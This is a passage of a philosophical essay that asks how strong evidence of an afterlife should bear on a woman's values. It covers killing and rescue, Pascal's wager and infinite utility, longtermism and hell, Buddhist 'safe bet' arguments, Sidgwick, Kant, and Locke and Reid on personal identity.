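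Hill (2025), in *Earthly life is not pointless for universalists*, denies that time on earth reduces anyone's time in heaven, because you will spend as many years there as you would like whether or not you live on earth first. Cyr had considered a reply of this sort. He grants that one can plausibly pair the goods of two endless stays in paradise one for one, but points out that at any given date the person who died later will have received fewer of them.

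Anna can compare the woman who died at 25 with the woman who died at 80 in two ways. If Anna compares them date by date, the woman who died at 25 is never worse off, and she is better off for the 55 years she spends in paradise while the other is still on earth. If Anna compares their first years in paradise, then their second years, and so on, the two stays are equally good, and the woman who died at 80 also had 55 more years on earth. When the afterlife is endless, adding up the years doesn't show which comparison is correct. When it is finite, the answer depends on when it ends. If everyone gets 600 years, dying early adds no time in paradise and takes away the remaining years on earth. If the afterlife ends for everyone on the same day, a person who dies early gets more of it.

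Hill also argues that nobody could have started off in heaven, because our existence depends on our earthly origins. This helps explain why there is an earth, but not why anyone should stay on it for long.

Uncertainty gives Anna another reason not to kill. Epicurus held that death cannot harm the dead because they no longer exist, and Burkhardt argues that even people who agree with him have a reason not to kill, because they could be wrong. The parallel with Anna is imperfect. Followers of Epicurus think that death does the victim no good either, so a small chance of harm is enough to tip the balance. Anna has to weigh the chance of harm against a possible benefit. Suppose that a stranger has 40 years left on earth, worth 10 units each, that paradise has a probability of 0.9, and that every year of early death adds a year of paradise. If *q* is the value of a year there, the stranger's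 expected gain from dying now is:

0.9 × 40 × *q* − 40 × 10 = 36*q* − 400

This is positive whenever *q* is more than about 11.1. So if Anna were 90% sure of paradise, her remaining doubt would protect the stranger only if paradise were hardly better than earth. But her 90% covers every kind of afterlife. If paradise accounts for only 30 of the 90 percentage points, *q* has to be more than about 33, and any chance that the dead go somewhere unpleasant raises that threshold further.

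### How the details of the afterlife matter

An early death can still be bad for a person on the way to paradise if the journey is not immediate. Cyr describes three beliefs that would make it so:

- Catholics traditionally believe that many of the saved first pass through purgatory. If its pains are worse than the penance they could have done on earth, people who die early may suffer more.
- Some Christian philosophers think that the dead experience nothing until their bodies rise on a fixed date. People who die early then lose years on earth and do not reach paradise any sooner.
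- There may be better and worse levels of paradise. People who die early may lose the chance to qualify for a better one.

The theologian John Hick suggested that people have a different reason to stay, because they need the hard choices of earthly life to form their characters. Cushing replies that babies who die have had no such choices. If they can form their characters after death, they didn't need earthly life, and if they can't, God has treated them very unfairly. This reply is strong if there is a perfectly good god, but Anna's afterlife might not have a god or be fair.

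Some beliefs about the afterlife make killing worse than it seemed. Hereth (2022), in *Self-Defense for Theists*, starts from the principle that people defending themselves may not do far more harm to an attacker than the attacker threatens to do to them. Suppose Cain tries to murder Abel, and God sends people who attempt murder to hell and others to heaven. If Abel kills Cain in self-defence, Cain goes to hell, whereas if Cain had killed Abel, Abel would have gone to heaven. Abel has then done far more harm than he prevented. But Hereth argues that if everyone goes to heaven, killing never harms anyone.

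Some people have acted on such beliefs. Hereth quotes the theologian John Piper on a group of missionaries in Ecuador, among them Jim Elliot, who had guns when local people attacked them with spears. The missionaries had agreed not to shoot, because they thought they were ready for heaven and their attackers were not. They died as a result. Their decision does not show that they had unusual ultimate values, since anyone who cared about the attackers' welfare and shared the missionaries' beliefs about hell would have had a strong reason to do the same.

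### The parts of the value that survive

The arguments about harm treat the wrongness of killing as a matter of how well the victim's life goes in total. Anna probably valued more than that:

| What Anna may have valued | If everyone survives death in a good afterlife |
|---|---|
| That people go on existing | Killing does not threaten it, and rescue does not protect it |
| Their years on earth | Killing still ends them, though a good life follows |
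| Their consent to what happens to them | Killing still ignores it |
| That people who love each other are not parted | Killing still parts them, at least until they meet again |

*Death, Deprivation and the Afterlife* (2021) explains why a better life elsewhere may not make up for lost years on earth. If someone takes a 100-dollar bill from you and gives you two, you lose nothing. But if someone takes your grandmother's ruby ring and gives you two bigger ones, you still lose something, because you cared about that ring. People care in the same way about particular friendships and unfinished work, so death can be bad for them even if they are better off overall afterwards.

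This shows that a killer would be taking something nobody can replace, and people normally think that only the owner may decide to give up such a thing. It does not answer Cushing's calculation, since it allows that the victims end up better off. *Death, Deprivation and the Afterlife* also imagines that a kidnapper takes your wife to a distant country, where she will have a wonderful life but can't contact you until you join her in thirty years. The paper uses the comparison to explain grief, but it applies equally well to killing. Most people would think the kidnapper had done something terrible, even if your wife became happier than before. If Anna agrees, a good part of her objection to killing never depended on the belief that death ends a person's existence.

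Cushing has two replies to the appeal to consent. The first is that people can give life-changing presents without asking, such as a million dollars to a stranger. The second is that parents already make decisions for babies without their consent, such as having them vaccinated. The first reply is weak because the stranger can give the money away, but the dead cannot come back. Cushing says only someone with doubts about heaven would want to come back, but Anna has doubts, and the person she would be deciding for may have them too. Everyone who stays on earth will die eventually, so staying keeps both possibilities open for a while.

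The second reply is harder to answer, since a baby has no settled wishes to override. Anna would have to rely on the other reasons against killing it. Killing the baby would part it from its parents and take away its years on earth, and she has little idea how babies fare after death. Parents who vaccinate a child have good evidence of what the vaccine will do, whereas Anna has learned only that there is an afterlife. If Cushing is right that a heaven of the usual kind would make earth pointless, the earth's existence is also some evidence that her afterlife is not of that kind. These reasons are enough to make killing a baby indefensible for her, but the objection now depends more on her ignorance than it did before the news.

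Rescue keeps most of its importance for similar reasons. A drowning man who shouts for help wants to stay with his family and finish what he was doing, and Anna can help him do that. But the news might still change how she ranks rescue against other kinds of help. Suppose she can pay either to save a stranger's life, worth 400 units, or to save six people from going blind, worth 360. Before the news, she should save the life. If she now thinks that without rescue the stranger would have a 90% chance of 40 extra years in an afterlife worth only 2 units a year, the rescue is worth 72 units less, or 328, and she should prevent the blindness. If she agrees with Hill that an early death adds no time in the afterlife, the rescue is still worth 400.

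### When the news is evidence about morality

The news can also bear on Anna's values apart from what it shows about the fate of the dead, because it may make a moral authority more probable. Ayer was right that an afterlife does not require a god, but it could still be more likely if there is one. Suppose that before the news Anna gave a 1% probability to an afterlife, 1% to a morally perfect god, and 0.6% to both. If her evidence bears on the god only through the afterlife, then raising her probability for an afterlife to 90% raises her probability for the god to about 54%, because 60% of 90% is 54%.

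How she should respond depends on why the god's opinion matters. If the god is merely powerful, she has a new reason to behave as it wishes but no reason to think its wishes good. If the god knows better than she does what is valuable, its approval is evidence, and she could change a terminal value for much the same reason she would change her mind about a fact. Some believers go further and hold that God's will makes things good. If Anna came to believe that, all her values would depend on something she had thought did not exist.

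This could restore some of the objection to killing that the news seemed to take away. Cushing doubts that a divine command against killing would settle the matter, because believers already allow exceptions, such as self-defence, and the command may have been about destroying people, not sending them to heaven. He adds that if everyone goes to heaven, no one would be punished for disobeying. That last point matters only if the command is a threat. If it comes from someone who knows what is good, Anna's being able to disobey it safely would not make killing right.

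But Anna has not heard any command. Cushing notes that, for all anyone knows, God might favour only the members of a tiny sect of snake handlers. A 54% probability that some perfect judge exists gives her a good reason to look for evidence of what it approves of, but until she finds some, she can't use that probability to decide which of her values to change.

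## Whether rewards after death should outweigh other values, or would spoil moral motives

Anna chose plan B after the news because preparing loses her 120 units before death and gains her 2 units a year afterwards. If the afterlife lasts *N* years, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of an afterlife is above 60/*N*. The threshold is 10% for 600 years, 1% for 6,000 years and one in 100,000 for six million years. For an endless afterlife the threshold is zero, so anyone who gives an endless afterlife any chance at all should prepare. Anna should therefore have been preparing before the news, which makes no difference to her choice between the two plans.

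### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal used this feature of endless goods to argue that people should commit themselves to God. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazālī had made a similar argument centuries earlier. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, set out Pascal's reasoning in a table. God exists with probability *p*, which can be any number above zero, and each *f* is a finite number:

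| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Do not wager for God | f₂ | f₃ | f₄ |

To wager is to believe in God or to live as if God exists. The expected utility of wagering is *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × f₁, which is infinite however small *p* is, while the expected utility of not wagering is finite. Some versions of the table replace f₂ with −∞ to represent endless punishment. Hájek and Jackson doubt that Pascal meant this, since he wrote that God's justice towards the damned is less vast than his mercy towards the saved.

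Everything Anna values in this life has finite value, so it belongs among the *f*s. If giving up bookbinding raised her chance of an infinite reward by one in a billion, she should give it up, and the same is true of her honesty and the time she spends with her children. She could love her children as much as ever, but that love would decide between two options only when both offered the same chance of an infinite reward.

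The classical versions of decision theory don't allow infinite utilities. They include a continuity axiom, which requires that if you prefer C to B and B to A, some gamble between C and A is exactly as good to you as B. If C is salvation, B is one dollar and A is nothing, and salvation is infinitely valuable, you will prefer any chance of salvation to the dollar, even one in a trillion. You will prefer the dollar only when the probability of salvation is zero. So no gamble is worth exactly a dollar to you, which violates the axiom.

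A worse problem is that infinite value also swamps the differences between actions, so an argument for sacrificing everything to the reward gives a person no reason to do one thing rather than another. Suppose Anna tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility is ½ × ∞ + ½ × f₄, which is infinite, so tossing the coin is as good as wagering outright. The same is true if she wagers only if she wins a lottery with a million tickets. Antony Duff and Alan Hájek pointed out that almost anything a person does leaves some chance that she will come to believe later, so even tying her shoes has infinite expected utility. Plan A is therefore as good as plan B, because Anna might drop plan A next year, and a 90% chance of paradise is no better than a 1% chance.

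Bradley Monton replies in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* that people can choose more than once. If Anna rolls a die and doesn't get the number that would have committed her, she faces the wager again. If she keeps rolling, she will almost certainly end up committed. This is a good answer to someone who uses the die to put off religion indefinitely. But it doesn't explain why committing herself today is better than rolling, and if tying her shoes also has infinite expected utility, nothing obliges her to roll again.

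### Comparing infinite rewards

Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, think the arithmetic is at fault. Anyone would prefer an eternity of ecstasy to an eternity of moderate contentment, and a 0.999999 chance of heaven to a 0.000001 chance of the same heaven, yet all four options have infinite expected utility. They propose calculating what each option is worth over a finite time, then seeing how the ratio between those values changes as the time grows. If ecstasy is worth 100 units a day and contentment 1, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 however long they last.

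They illustrate the method with Peter, who is choosing between eight worldviews, which they simplify drastically. He receives the reward if he adopts the true one and the penalty if he adopts another:

| Worldview | Peter's probability | Reward per year | Penalty per year | How long they last | Value per year of adopting it, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 100 years | 0.6 |
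| Universalism (everyone goes to heaven) | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | For ever | 0.6 |
| Plato | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 years | 0.6 |
| Buddhism | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 100 trillion years | 0.6 |
| Mormonism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | For ever | 1.2 |
| Hinduism | 0.03 | 10 | 10 | For ever | 1.2 |
| Islam | 0.03 | 10 | 20 | For ever | 1.5 |
| Christianity | 0.01 | 10 | 20 | For ever | 0.9 |

Atheism does best over the first hundred years, and Buddhism does best over 100 trillion years. After that, only worldviews with an endless afterlife still count. If Peter adopts Islam, he can expect 2 units a year from universalism and 0.3 from Islam, minus 0.3 each for Mormonism and Hinduism and 0.2 for Christianity, for a total of 1.5. This is the highest total, so by this method he should adopt Islam. Tossing a coin between Islam and atheism would give him only 1.05, so the method also removes the problem with coins and dice.

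A drawback of this method is that it favours whichever religion's hell would be worst. Peter thinks Islam, Mormonism and Hinduism equally probable, and Islam wins only because Jackson and Rogers gave it a hell twice as painful. They limit this problem by assuming that nobody can feel infinite pleasure in a single moment, but Peter still has to compare the pains of several hells without evidence about any of them.

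Finite goods also still cannot outweigh infinite ones under this method. Peter gives atheism, Plato and Buddhism a combined probability of 70%, yet they have no influence on his final choice. Even 100 trillion happy years have no weight. Jackson and Rogers accept this, saying that finite consequences matter only for breaking ties between infinite ones. In an endless afterlife, Anna could expect 1.8 units a year from plan B and 1.89 from plan C, so by this method she should choose plan C and give up everything good in her remaining forty years to make the afterlife 5% better.

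Moral objections are no more successful. One is that it is irresponsible to adopt a belief for gain. Jackson and Rogers answer that Peter can subtract some value for breaking the moral rule. But a one-time loss shrinks to nothing when he averages it over an endless future. The same would be true if conversion required him to betray a friend. A moral rule counted this way makes no difference to the average unless the loss recurs for ever.

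### Rival gods and uncertain rules

Pascal's table has only one source of infinite reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* point out that other sources need not be gods, since a machine that gave everybody supreme pleasure would also count, and that a perverse god might punish people who wager for him and reward those who don't. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggest that undiscovered laws of nature might cause atheists to feel eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Once every row of the table contains both ∞ and −∞, ordinary arithmetic can't rank the rows.

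Jackson and Rogers can rank them if the probabilities differ. They also discuss the worry, which they credit to Homer Simpson, that going to the wrong church every week makes the right god angrier and angrier. They compare two children whose parents invite them to a wedding anniversary. One brings a present that isn't quite what the parents wanted, and the other ignores the invitation and says the parents don't exist. The first is surely the better child. This is reassuring if the god has the feelings of a decent parent, but Peter doesn't know whether it does.

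Anna has strong evidence of an afterlife but hardly any about its rules. If she thinks a judge is as likely to reward her bookbinding as to punish it, the infinite prospects cancel out and she can decide by the values she already has. But if she thinks punishment is even one part in a trillion more likely than reward, they no longer cancel out, and she should close the workshop.

Anna probably doesn't have probabilities that precise. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry, and most people couldn't say even whether it is more or less than half. Anna knows even less about what supernatural judges like. If her probabilities for a judge who likes bookbinding and a judge who dislikes it are vague ranges that overlap, neither prospect is definitely better, and she can rationally let her earthly values decide. But if she finds it much more credible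 that the next world favours honest people than that it favours liars, the infinite stakes support honesty, and vagueness no longer gives her a reason to let her earthly values decide.

She could also ignore extremely small probabilities. The usual argument for this is Nick Bostrom's story of an unarmed mugger who offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver. The wallet is worth one happy day to him and the offer is worth 100 in expectation, so he hands the wallet over. Many people conclude that he should have treated the chance as zero. But it's hard to say how small a chance must be before it can be ignored, and Hájek and Jackson report an argument by Petra Kosonen that people who discount small probabilities can end up accepting a series of bets on which they are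 certain to lose. Ignoring tiny probabilities might save the workshop, but it wouldn't help Anna with the afterlife itself, which she thinks is 90% likely.

### Limits on what an afterlife can be worth

A more thorough defence is to deny that anything has infinite value. Some decision theorists hold that utility is bounded, meaning that no outcome can be worth more than some finite amount. Suppose that an endless afterlife under plan B is worth 10,000 units to Anna. Plan B is then worth 280 + 10,000*p*, and it beats plan A when *p* is above 1.2%. At 1% it was worth 380, so she was right not to prepare. The news matters to her choice again, because at 90% plan B is worth 9,280.

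Bounded utility doesn't by itself protect Anna's other values, because the bound might be very high. As Hájek and Jackson note, a defender of Pascal needs only a finite reward large enough to win over the person who assigns the smallest positive probability to God's existence. If the bound were 10 million units, Anna should have prepared at any probability above 0.0012%. How much of this life she should give up depends on how much she thinks an endless life could be worth, and the theory of bounded utility doesn't determine that value.

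Anna might limit the afterlife's total value by caring less about later years. If each year after death counts for 1% less than the year before, two units a year for ever add up to only 200, and plan B is better only when the afterlife has a probability above 60%. Jackson and Rogers object that discounting weakens the wager only if a person stops caring altogether at some date. Someone who stopped caring after 500 years, they argue, would absurdly accept a dollar now in return for 500 years of torture starting after that date. They are right about such a person, but they overlook that a steady 1% reduction gives a finite total without any cut-off. A milder version of their objection still applies, since a year of torture five centuries after Anna's death would count less than a hundredth as much as a year of torture straight after it.

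A bound that doesn't depend on dates is easier to defend. Anna might think that the second thousand years of bliss would add less to her life than the first, as a tenth holiday adds less than a first. But she would then have to be almost indifferent between a very long happy life and one a thousand times as long, and it is less clear that she could take the same view of pain.

### Charity and the possibility of hell

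Some people who believe that infinite value takes priority over finite value have asked where they should give their money. A charity that prevents malaria could conceivably do infinite good, for instance if helping someone strengthens a friendship that continues in heaven, but the same is true of any act of kindness, so this is no reason to prefer that charity. Converting people might bring them to heaven. Preventing human extinction might do more, because the future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, all of whom might have endless afterlives. Later generations will also probably know more about how to achieve infinite goods. This reasoning reaches much the same conclusion as longtermism, the view that making the distant future go well is among our main moral priorities.

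The argument depends heavily on where the extra people would go. If most of them would go to hell, preventing extinction would be a catastrophe. It also depends on there being no other route to an infinite good. *Christians and effective altruism* points out that Christians have less reason than secular people to regard extinction as the loss of everything, because they believe a world of infinite goodness begins when humanity as we know it ends. The essay argues that evangelism is extremely important on Christian premises, since many Christians believe that people outside their religion risk an eternity of torture. But it denies that Christians can treat every risk of eternal torture as outweighing all finite suffering, because the Bible also commands them to help the poor, so a Christian who follows this advice doesn't maximise despite believing that the stakes are infinite.

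Sampson, in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell*, argues that secular longtermists are already committed to taking hell seriously. By "religious catastrophe" he means trillions of people going to hell for ever because they rejected the true god or religion. He compares this with risks that longtermists already work to reduce, and lists estimates for the next century, such as a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Those disasters would be finitely bad, whereas an eternal hell would be infinitely bad or would get worse without end. He thinks a religious catastrophe is also at least about as probable. In a 2020 survey, about 19% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, and if a third of those believe in hell, then about 6% of philosophers do, in a notably sceptical profession.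 He concludes that longtermists must either support work against religious catastrophe, such as missions, or abandon every cause whose expected value is no higher than that of such work. Since he doesn't ask longtermists to adopt any religious belief themselves, they can't reply that believing for the sake of a reward is impossible or shabby.

The 6% of philosophers who may believe in hell are weak evidence that it exists, because a belief can be common when parents teach it to their children. One commenter on Sampson's summary adds that people might invent stories of hell to control others. Even if hell is probable, a donor needs to know that money would keep people out of it. A mission that converted people from the true religion to a false one would put them in hell. Sampson suggests dividing the money between religions according to their probability, but he has just argued that a person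 offered two lottery tickets for infinite bliss should take the one with the better chance. Rival missions would also undo some of each other's work.

His dilemma does apply to longtermists who say that no probability is too small to matter if the stakes are large enough. It may also apply to Anna. If hell makes up a fifth of her probability for an afterlife, the news has raised her probability of hell from 0.2% to 18%. She can then no longer dismiss hell as far-fetched, but she has learned nothing about how to keep anyone out of it.

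### Whether heaven would make life on earth matter less

Anna could base all her choices on the next life and still think her children and her books are as valuable as ever. But comparing them with the next life might make them seem worthless. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz has raised this problem for people who think that a life on earth can be meaningful by itself, but that God and a soul would give it far more meaning. If life in heaven has infinite meaning, the finite meaning of raising a child or discovering a law of physics seems like nothing. T. J. Mawson answers that heaven makes earthly life meaningless only relative to heaven, and that in absolute terms earthly life keeps all its meaning.

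Mawson is right about the goods themselves, which do not lose value when someone discovers a greater good. A book that Anna binds well is just as well made if she will live for ever. If she came to think that her work had never been worth anything, she would be wrongly inferring that it is worthless because something else is worth more.

His answer is less reassuring about the person who values them. In Scheffler's sense, valuing bookbinding means seeing reasons to do it and having feelings about it, as well as believing it is good. Suppose that Anna's reasons to do with the next life outweigh her reasons to bind books whenever the two compete. She can still recognise her reasons to bind books. But after some years of never acting on them, she may stop noticing them, and she may also feel less disappointed by a badly sewn spine. She would then have stopped valuing bookbinding without gaining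 any reason to think she was wrong to value it. This is less likely to happen with earthly goods that she thinks would also be part of what makes heaven good, as she probably thinks of her children.

### A life that is good either way

Anna's trouble with rival judges resembles one that the Kalamas, the people of a town called Kesaputta, brought to the Buddha. In Access to Insight's *Kalama Sutta*, which Thanissaro Bhikkhu translated from the Pali, they complain that every visiting teacher praises his own doctrine and pours contempt on the others. The Buddha tells them not to go by scripture, tradition, logical conjecture or probability. They should give up the qualities that they know for themselves lead to harm and that wise people criticise, and the examples he gives are greed, aversion and delusion. A greedy person kills, steals and lies, and this brings lasting suffering. Someone whose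 mind is free from hostility and ill will, on the other hand, gains four assurances:

- If there is a world after death where actions bear fruit, she will go to a good one.
- If there is no such world, she still lives at ease here and now.
- If evil comes to those who do evil, it won't touch her, because she has wished none on anyone.
- If it does not, she is pure in any case.

Decision theorists call this a dominance argument. Whatever the world is like, a person without ill will does at least as well as a person with it, so the argument works without estimating how likely an afterlife is or how good it would be. Hájek and Jackson note that Pascal also gave dominance arguments for God, though people usually use "Pascal's wager" to mean his argument from expected utility.

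*A Safe Bet*, a translation of the Apannaka Sutta, contains a similar argument. *Apaṇṇaka* can describe an unloaded die, or a position that holds whichever side of a dispute is right. The Buddha is speaking to householders who have found no teacher they trust. He says that people who deny a next world and behave accordingly are safe after death if they are right, though observant people criticise them now. If they are wrong, they have "made a bad throw twice", because they are criticised now and then go to hell. Someone who accepts a next world and lives well has praise now and a good destination later. In the introduction, the translator compares this argument with Pascal's wager, with the difference that a blameless life is its own reward even if nothing follows death.

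The sutta assumes that people who deny the next world are likely to behave badly. Anna, who was honest for years without believing in one, is a counterexample. But the bet doesn't need this assumption. Its rewards depend on how a person lives, so Anna could have won it before she heard the news. The bet does need a next world that treats good people at least as well as bad ones, so a perverse judge would defeat it, as he would Pascal's wager.

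A safe bet must also leave a person no worse off overall in this life. Plan B isn't a safe bet, because it leaves Anna 120 units worse off if death is the end. Honesty may be one, if the trust and peace of mind it brings are worth more than what she would gain by lying. For values like honesty, learning of an afterlife gives her another reason to live as she already had reason to, without requiring her to sacrifice earthly goods for a later reward. But the two suttas can't settle what she should do when acting well would ruin her.

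### Sidgwick's conflict between duty and self-interest

Henry Sidgwick thought that such cases exist and that they expose a fault in practical reason itself. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he accepted two principles that he found undeniable. One is that it is reasonable for each person to seek her own greatest happiness over her life as a whole. The other is that, from an impartial point of view, no one's happiness matters more than anyone else's, so a person ought to do what is best for everyone. The two principles usually lead to much the same conduct, since people who treat others badly tend to suffer for it. But they conflict for a soldier who can save his comrades only by dying.

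If there is an afterlife in which people who do their duty are happier for it, the soldier loses nothing by staying, and the two principles agree. If there is not, one rational principle requires him to stay and the other requires him to run, and Sidgwick found no third principle to decide between them. He looked for evidence of an afterlife rather than inferring that there must be one because it would reconcile the principles. In 1882 he became the first president of the Society for Psychical Research, which investigated reports of ghosts and messages from the dead.

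Anna seems to have found what he was looking for, but an afterlife alone does not fully resolve his conflict. Suppose that giving honest evidence in court would reduce her own happiness by 100 units. If her entire 90% probability of an afterlife went to afterlives that reward such honesty, she could expect to gain overall if the reward was worth more than about 111 units. If those afterlives had only a 30% probability, the reward would have to be worth more than about 333 units. An afterlife in which everyone fares equally well wouldn't compensate her at all, though it might help the soldier, since he would lose less by dying young.

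When the news settles the conflict, it changes neither principle. Anna learns only that she doesn't have to choose between them. Someone torn between the two could reasonably consider this the best part of the discovery.

### Kant on the danger of knowing

Immanuel Kant thought that it would be a disaster to know such a thing for certain. He did not object to the hope. He held that morality itself gives people grounds for faith in God and in immortality. But near the end of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he asks what would happen if we had knowledge in place of faith, and his answer relies on these premises:

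1. An act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty, out of respect for the moral law, and not to gain or avoid something.
2. People's inclinations speak first, and what they demand is happiness.
3. People acquire the strength to act from duty by struggling against their inclinations.
4. If we knew of God and eternity, we would have them constantly before our eyes, because we are as certain of what we can prove as of what we see.
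5. With such a powerful motive always at hand, people would obey the law without any struggle.

Kant concludes that people would then do most right acts from fear, a few from hope and none from duty. They would behave impeccably, but like puppets that make all the right gestures with no life in them. He therefore thinks it fortunate that we cannot have this knowledge.

In *God's Awful Majesty Before Our Eyes* (2017), Tyler Paytas uses the passage to explain why a loving God might stay hidden. If God revealed himself, people would no longer experience a conflict between self-interest and the moral law. On Paytas's reading, people need to experience that conflict to discover that they are free to act against their own interest, and they must discover this before they can learn to respect the law for its own sake. So for Kant, people can become good only through the conflict that Sidgwick hoped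 an afterlife would remove.

The obvious reply is that a person can know of a reward without acting for it. A nurse who knows she will be paid may still sit up with a patient because he is frightened. According to *Kant on the Wise Adaptation of Our Cognitive Faculties*, Eric Watkins makes this objection on Kant's own terms. Kant seems committed to the view that a person can always act from duty, whatever her inclinations, even if she is terrified of hell. Paytas answers by appealing to Kant's account of respect for the moral law.

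Watkins's objection defeats the claim that nobody could act from duty. But it doesn't rule out that hardly anyone would, or that people would never learn how. A child who grew up certain of hell might never find out whether she cared about honesty apart from avoiding hell, because doing her duty would always have been the safe choice too. Someone who learns of an afterlife at forty has already been through the struggle in Kant's third premise. Anna told the truth when it was to her disadvantage and she expected no reward for it after death. If she now wonders whether she is honest only out of fear, she can look at how she acted before she learned of the afterlife.

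Anna also has a probability of 90%, not the certainty Kant describes, and her evidence is for an afterlife, which need not include a judge. It is unclear how much these differences protect her motives. By Pascal's arithmetic, even a 1% chance of endless punishment justifies terror, so if people's fears followed expected utility, our present uncertainty would already have spoiled everyone's motives. In practice, remote and abstract dangers seldom frighten people in proportion to their size. Kant's fourth premise, that we would have eternity constantly before our eyes, therefore depends as much on what people vividly imagine as on what they know. If Anna worked out her 90% from old records, she may rarely think about the afterlife, whereas a vision of hell would keep it in her mind more, even if it left her less certain.

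A judge might also care about motives. If he rewards only those who act from duty, Anna can't earn the reward by acting for its sake. But the reward would still give her a reason to become someone who acts from duty, much as Socrates urged his friends to become good. If she practised generosity out of prudence until she cared about the people she helped, Kant would deny that her early acts had moral worth. But he would have no reason to deny that the later ones did if by then she would have gone on helping without the reward.

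A person who learns of an afterlife that rewards good conduct will find it hard to tell whether she would behave well without the reward. If she was honest before she learned of it, she has some evidence about her honesty, but she has no such evidence about a habit of giving to the poor that she took up afterwards. If the afterlife rewards generosity, she will never lose more by giving than she gains. She might learn something from how she feels when a gift fails to reach anyone. If she is relieved that it still counts in her favour, she was giving for the reward.

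## Whether the one who lives after death would be the same person

Anna has reason to fear hell or hope for a reward for her own sake only if the person who lives after death is Anna, or is related to her in some other way that makes self-concern fitting. Suppose that the 2 units a year she expects after death under plan B consist entirely of the survivor's own happiness, and that she would give up nothing for a stranger in the next world. She then has to multiply those units by the probability that the survivor is Anna, as well as by her 90% probability of an afterlife. Plan B beats plan A only if the survivor has more than a one in nine chance of being Anna.

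Even if people came back from the dead and swore that they were the same people as before, this could not settle whether Anna would be the same person after death. Perfect copies of those people would sincerely swear the same thing. Anna needs to know what it would take for someone to be her.

### The same soul

One view is that Anna goes wherever her immaterial soul goes. If so, she could survive in nearly every kind of afterlife, and the decay of her body need not affect her.

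John Locke thought that having the same soul was not enough to make someone the same person. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he imagines a man whose soul once belonged to Nestor or Thersites, who were at the siege of Troy, but who remembers nothing they did. Locke thinks the man has no more reason to regard their actions as his own than the actions of anyone else who ever lived. Having Nestor's soul would not make him Nestor, just as having some of the atoms from Nestor's body would not.

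Locke's example is about the past, but it also applies to the future. If Anna's soul will belong to a baby who remembers nothing of her, on Locke's view she has no more stake in that baby's happiness than in any other baby's. If rebirth without memory again makes up 80 of her 90 percentage points, plans A and B are worth the same to her.

A believer in souls can answer that Anna would still be there but would have forgotten her earlier life. People do fear what will happen to them after they lose their memories. Someone in the early stages of dementia, for example, may dread being in pain in the last stages, when she will no longer know who she is. This is a fair reply to Locke, but it supports the view that identity depends on the body as much as the view that it depends on the soul, because the patient will still have the same body and much of the same brain. A soul reborn without memories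 would bring with it nothing that Anna could recognise as hers.

Locke also points out that people can't be sure they have kept the same soul. If another soul replaced Anna's last night and took over all her memories, she would not have noticed. It is hard to believe that all her hopes for the future depend on whether that happened.

### The same consciousness

Locke's own account depends on separating the same *man* from the same *person*. A man is a living human animal, while a person is a thinking being that can, through consciousness, "consider itself as itself" at different times and places. A person therefore extends as far back as she can be conscious of past thoughts and actions. Locke imagines the soul of a prince, with its consciousness of the prince's life, entering the body of a cobbler whose own soul has just left. Everyone else would take him for the cobbler, and he would be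 the same man as the cobbler. But he would be the same person as the prince, and accountable only for the prince's actions.

On this account, Anna could survive in a new body as long as she was still conscious of her life on earth. She might not even need the same soul. Locke thought it more probable that each consciousness belongs to a single soul, but he saw no proof that it could not pass from one soul to another.

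Locke cared about personal identity partly because he believed in a last judgment. If someone suffers now for what he did in an earlier life, and nothing could make him conscious of having done it, Locke asks, "what difference is there between that punishment and being created miserable?" Human courts punish a drunkard for things he doesn't remember because they can't tell whether he has forgotten. God can tell, so Locke expects that nobody will have to answer on the last day for something he knows nothing about. If Locke is right, the threat of a miserable rebirth gives Anna no selfish reason to behave well unless the one who is reborn will remember her life.

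Locke saw that, for all anyone knows, one soul could seem to remember doing what another soul did, and then be punished for it. He trusted God's goodness to prevent this. Anna can't rely on that, because her afterlife may not have a god.

Thomas Reid found a more serious fault. Reid, in *Memory*, imagines a boy who is beaten for robbing an orchard, becomes a young officer who captures an enemy standard, and ends up as a general. The officer remembers the beating. The general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the beating. Locke's account then has these consequences:

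1. The officer is the same person as the boy, because he remembers the beating.
2. The general is the same person as the officer, because he remembers capturing the standard.
3. The general is therefore the same person as the boy, because identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C.
4. The general is not the same person as the boy, because he doesn't remember the beating.

The third and fourth statements contradict each other because memory isn't transitive. A person can remember a time when she remembered something she has since forgotten.

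In a long afterlife, this would probably happen to everyone. Suppose the survivor slowly loses Anna's memories of earth and has none left after 200 years. By Locke's test, only the first 200 of the 600 years after death would be Anna's, and plan B would be worth 640 units instead of 1,360. But 300 years after Anna's death, the survivor still remembers being the person of 150 years earlier, who remembered Anna's life on earth. By the same test, the later years would be Anna's after all.

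Reid himself thought that a person is a thinking thing without parts, so nobody can be partly the same person and partly not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he held that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person. The general can be the boy without remembering being him. For Reid, remembering an action makes a person certain that she did it, but it doesn't make her the one who did it. This is plausible, but it is of little use to Anna in advance, since she can't remember the future and, if she survives, will find out only afterwards.

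### The same body

Materialists about people deny that anyone has an immaterial soul. Many of them think a person is a living body, in which case Anna will exist after death only if her body does. Even Thomas Aquinas, who believed in souls, held that the same person can't rise again without the same body. The University of Notre Dame's *What am I?*, a lecture on life after death, describes his worry that if one person has eaten another, the same flesh has belonged to both, and God can't give all of it back to each.

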